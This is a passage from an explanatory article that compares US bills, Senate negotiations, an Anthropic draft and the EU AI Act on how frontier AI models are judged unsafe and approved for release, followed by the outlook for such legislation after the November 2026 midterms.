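| Gottheimer–Lawler | Models that Commerce regulations cover | Dangerous cyber or weapons abilities; no reported limit | The NSA, which must object in time | The NSA |
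| Sanders–Casar | At least 10²⁵ operations | Rules the new department would write; no superintelligence | The developer | The new department |
| Senate negotiators | The most capable models | "Unsafe", with details under negotiation | Undecided | Officials, then a court if the company sues |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people dead or seriously injured, from listed causes | The Commerce Department | A federal judge |
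| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | The developer's own criteria, then "serious and substantiated concern" | The developer at first, then the Commission | The developer, unless the Commission steps in |

The next table covers timing and appeals, and what happens to the model in the example while the two estimates remain in dispute.

| | Deadline for officials | If officials do nothing | Appeal | The disputed model meanwhile |
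|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | None for finishing tests | Unclear; the developer can argue that it has complied | None in the bill | On sale once the developer has complied |
| Gottheimer–Lawler | 30 days, plus 30 | The developer may release the model | None reported | Off the market for up to 60 days, or until the developer follows the NSA's advice |
| Sanders–Casar | None reported | The model stays off the market | None reported | Off the market |
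| Senate negotiators | None reported | The model stays on sale | Federal court | On sale unless officials block it |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | The model stays on sale | Higher courts | On sale unless a judge halts it |
| EU AI Act | None before release | The model stays on sale | EU courts | On sale unless the Commission restricts it |

None of these texts sets a maximum probability of harm. Adding one would not settle the example, because the developer's and evaluator's estimates would fall on opposite sides of any limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A law could instead specify which estimate counts when qualified people disagree, for instance the highest one that an independent evaluator can defend. That would protect the public but give the most pessimistic evaluator a great deal of power.

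Officials could also look for a smaller release that both sides would accept. If limiting the model to vetted customers cut the chance of misuse tenfold, the evaluator's estimate would drop to 1 in 1,000 and the developer's to 1 in 100,000. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme could only suggest this restriction, while the NSA could recommend it under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill and the Commission can already require it.

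### After the midterms

Any bill that this Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after the day it was introduced. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in November, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill had only just reached two House committees. The AI measures with the most momentum in December concern chip exports to China, and House leaders of both parties want to add these measures to the annual defence bill.

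Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the Sanders–Casar bill, wants a pause on advanced AI to top her party's agenda from the first day.

Democrats will not have the votes to do that alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Democrats are four short. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any law before 2029 needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. That favours proposals with sponsors from both parties, although Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's timetable or its Commerce Committee.

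Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. It is unclear which committee would handle such a bill, because some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI that might take over their work.

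Experience in the states suggests that disclosure has better prospects than approval. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the strictest state proposals on frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. Gottheimer, whose own bill is one of the stricter ones, said in November that Congress would not be able to "boil the ocean on day one". He hopes to start with national security and critical infrastructure.
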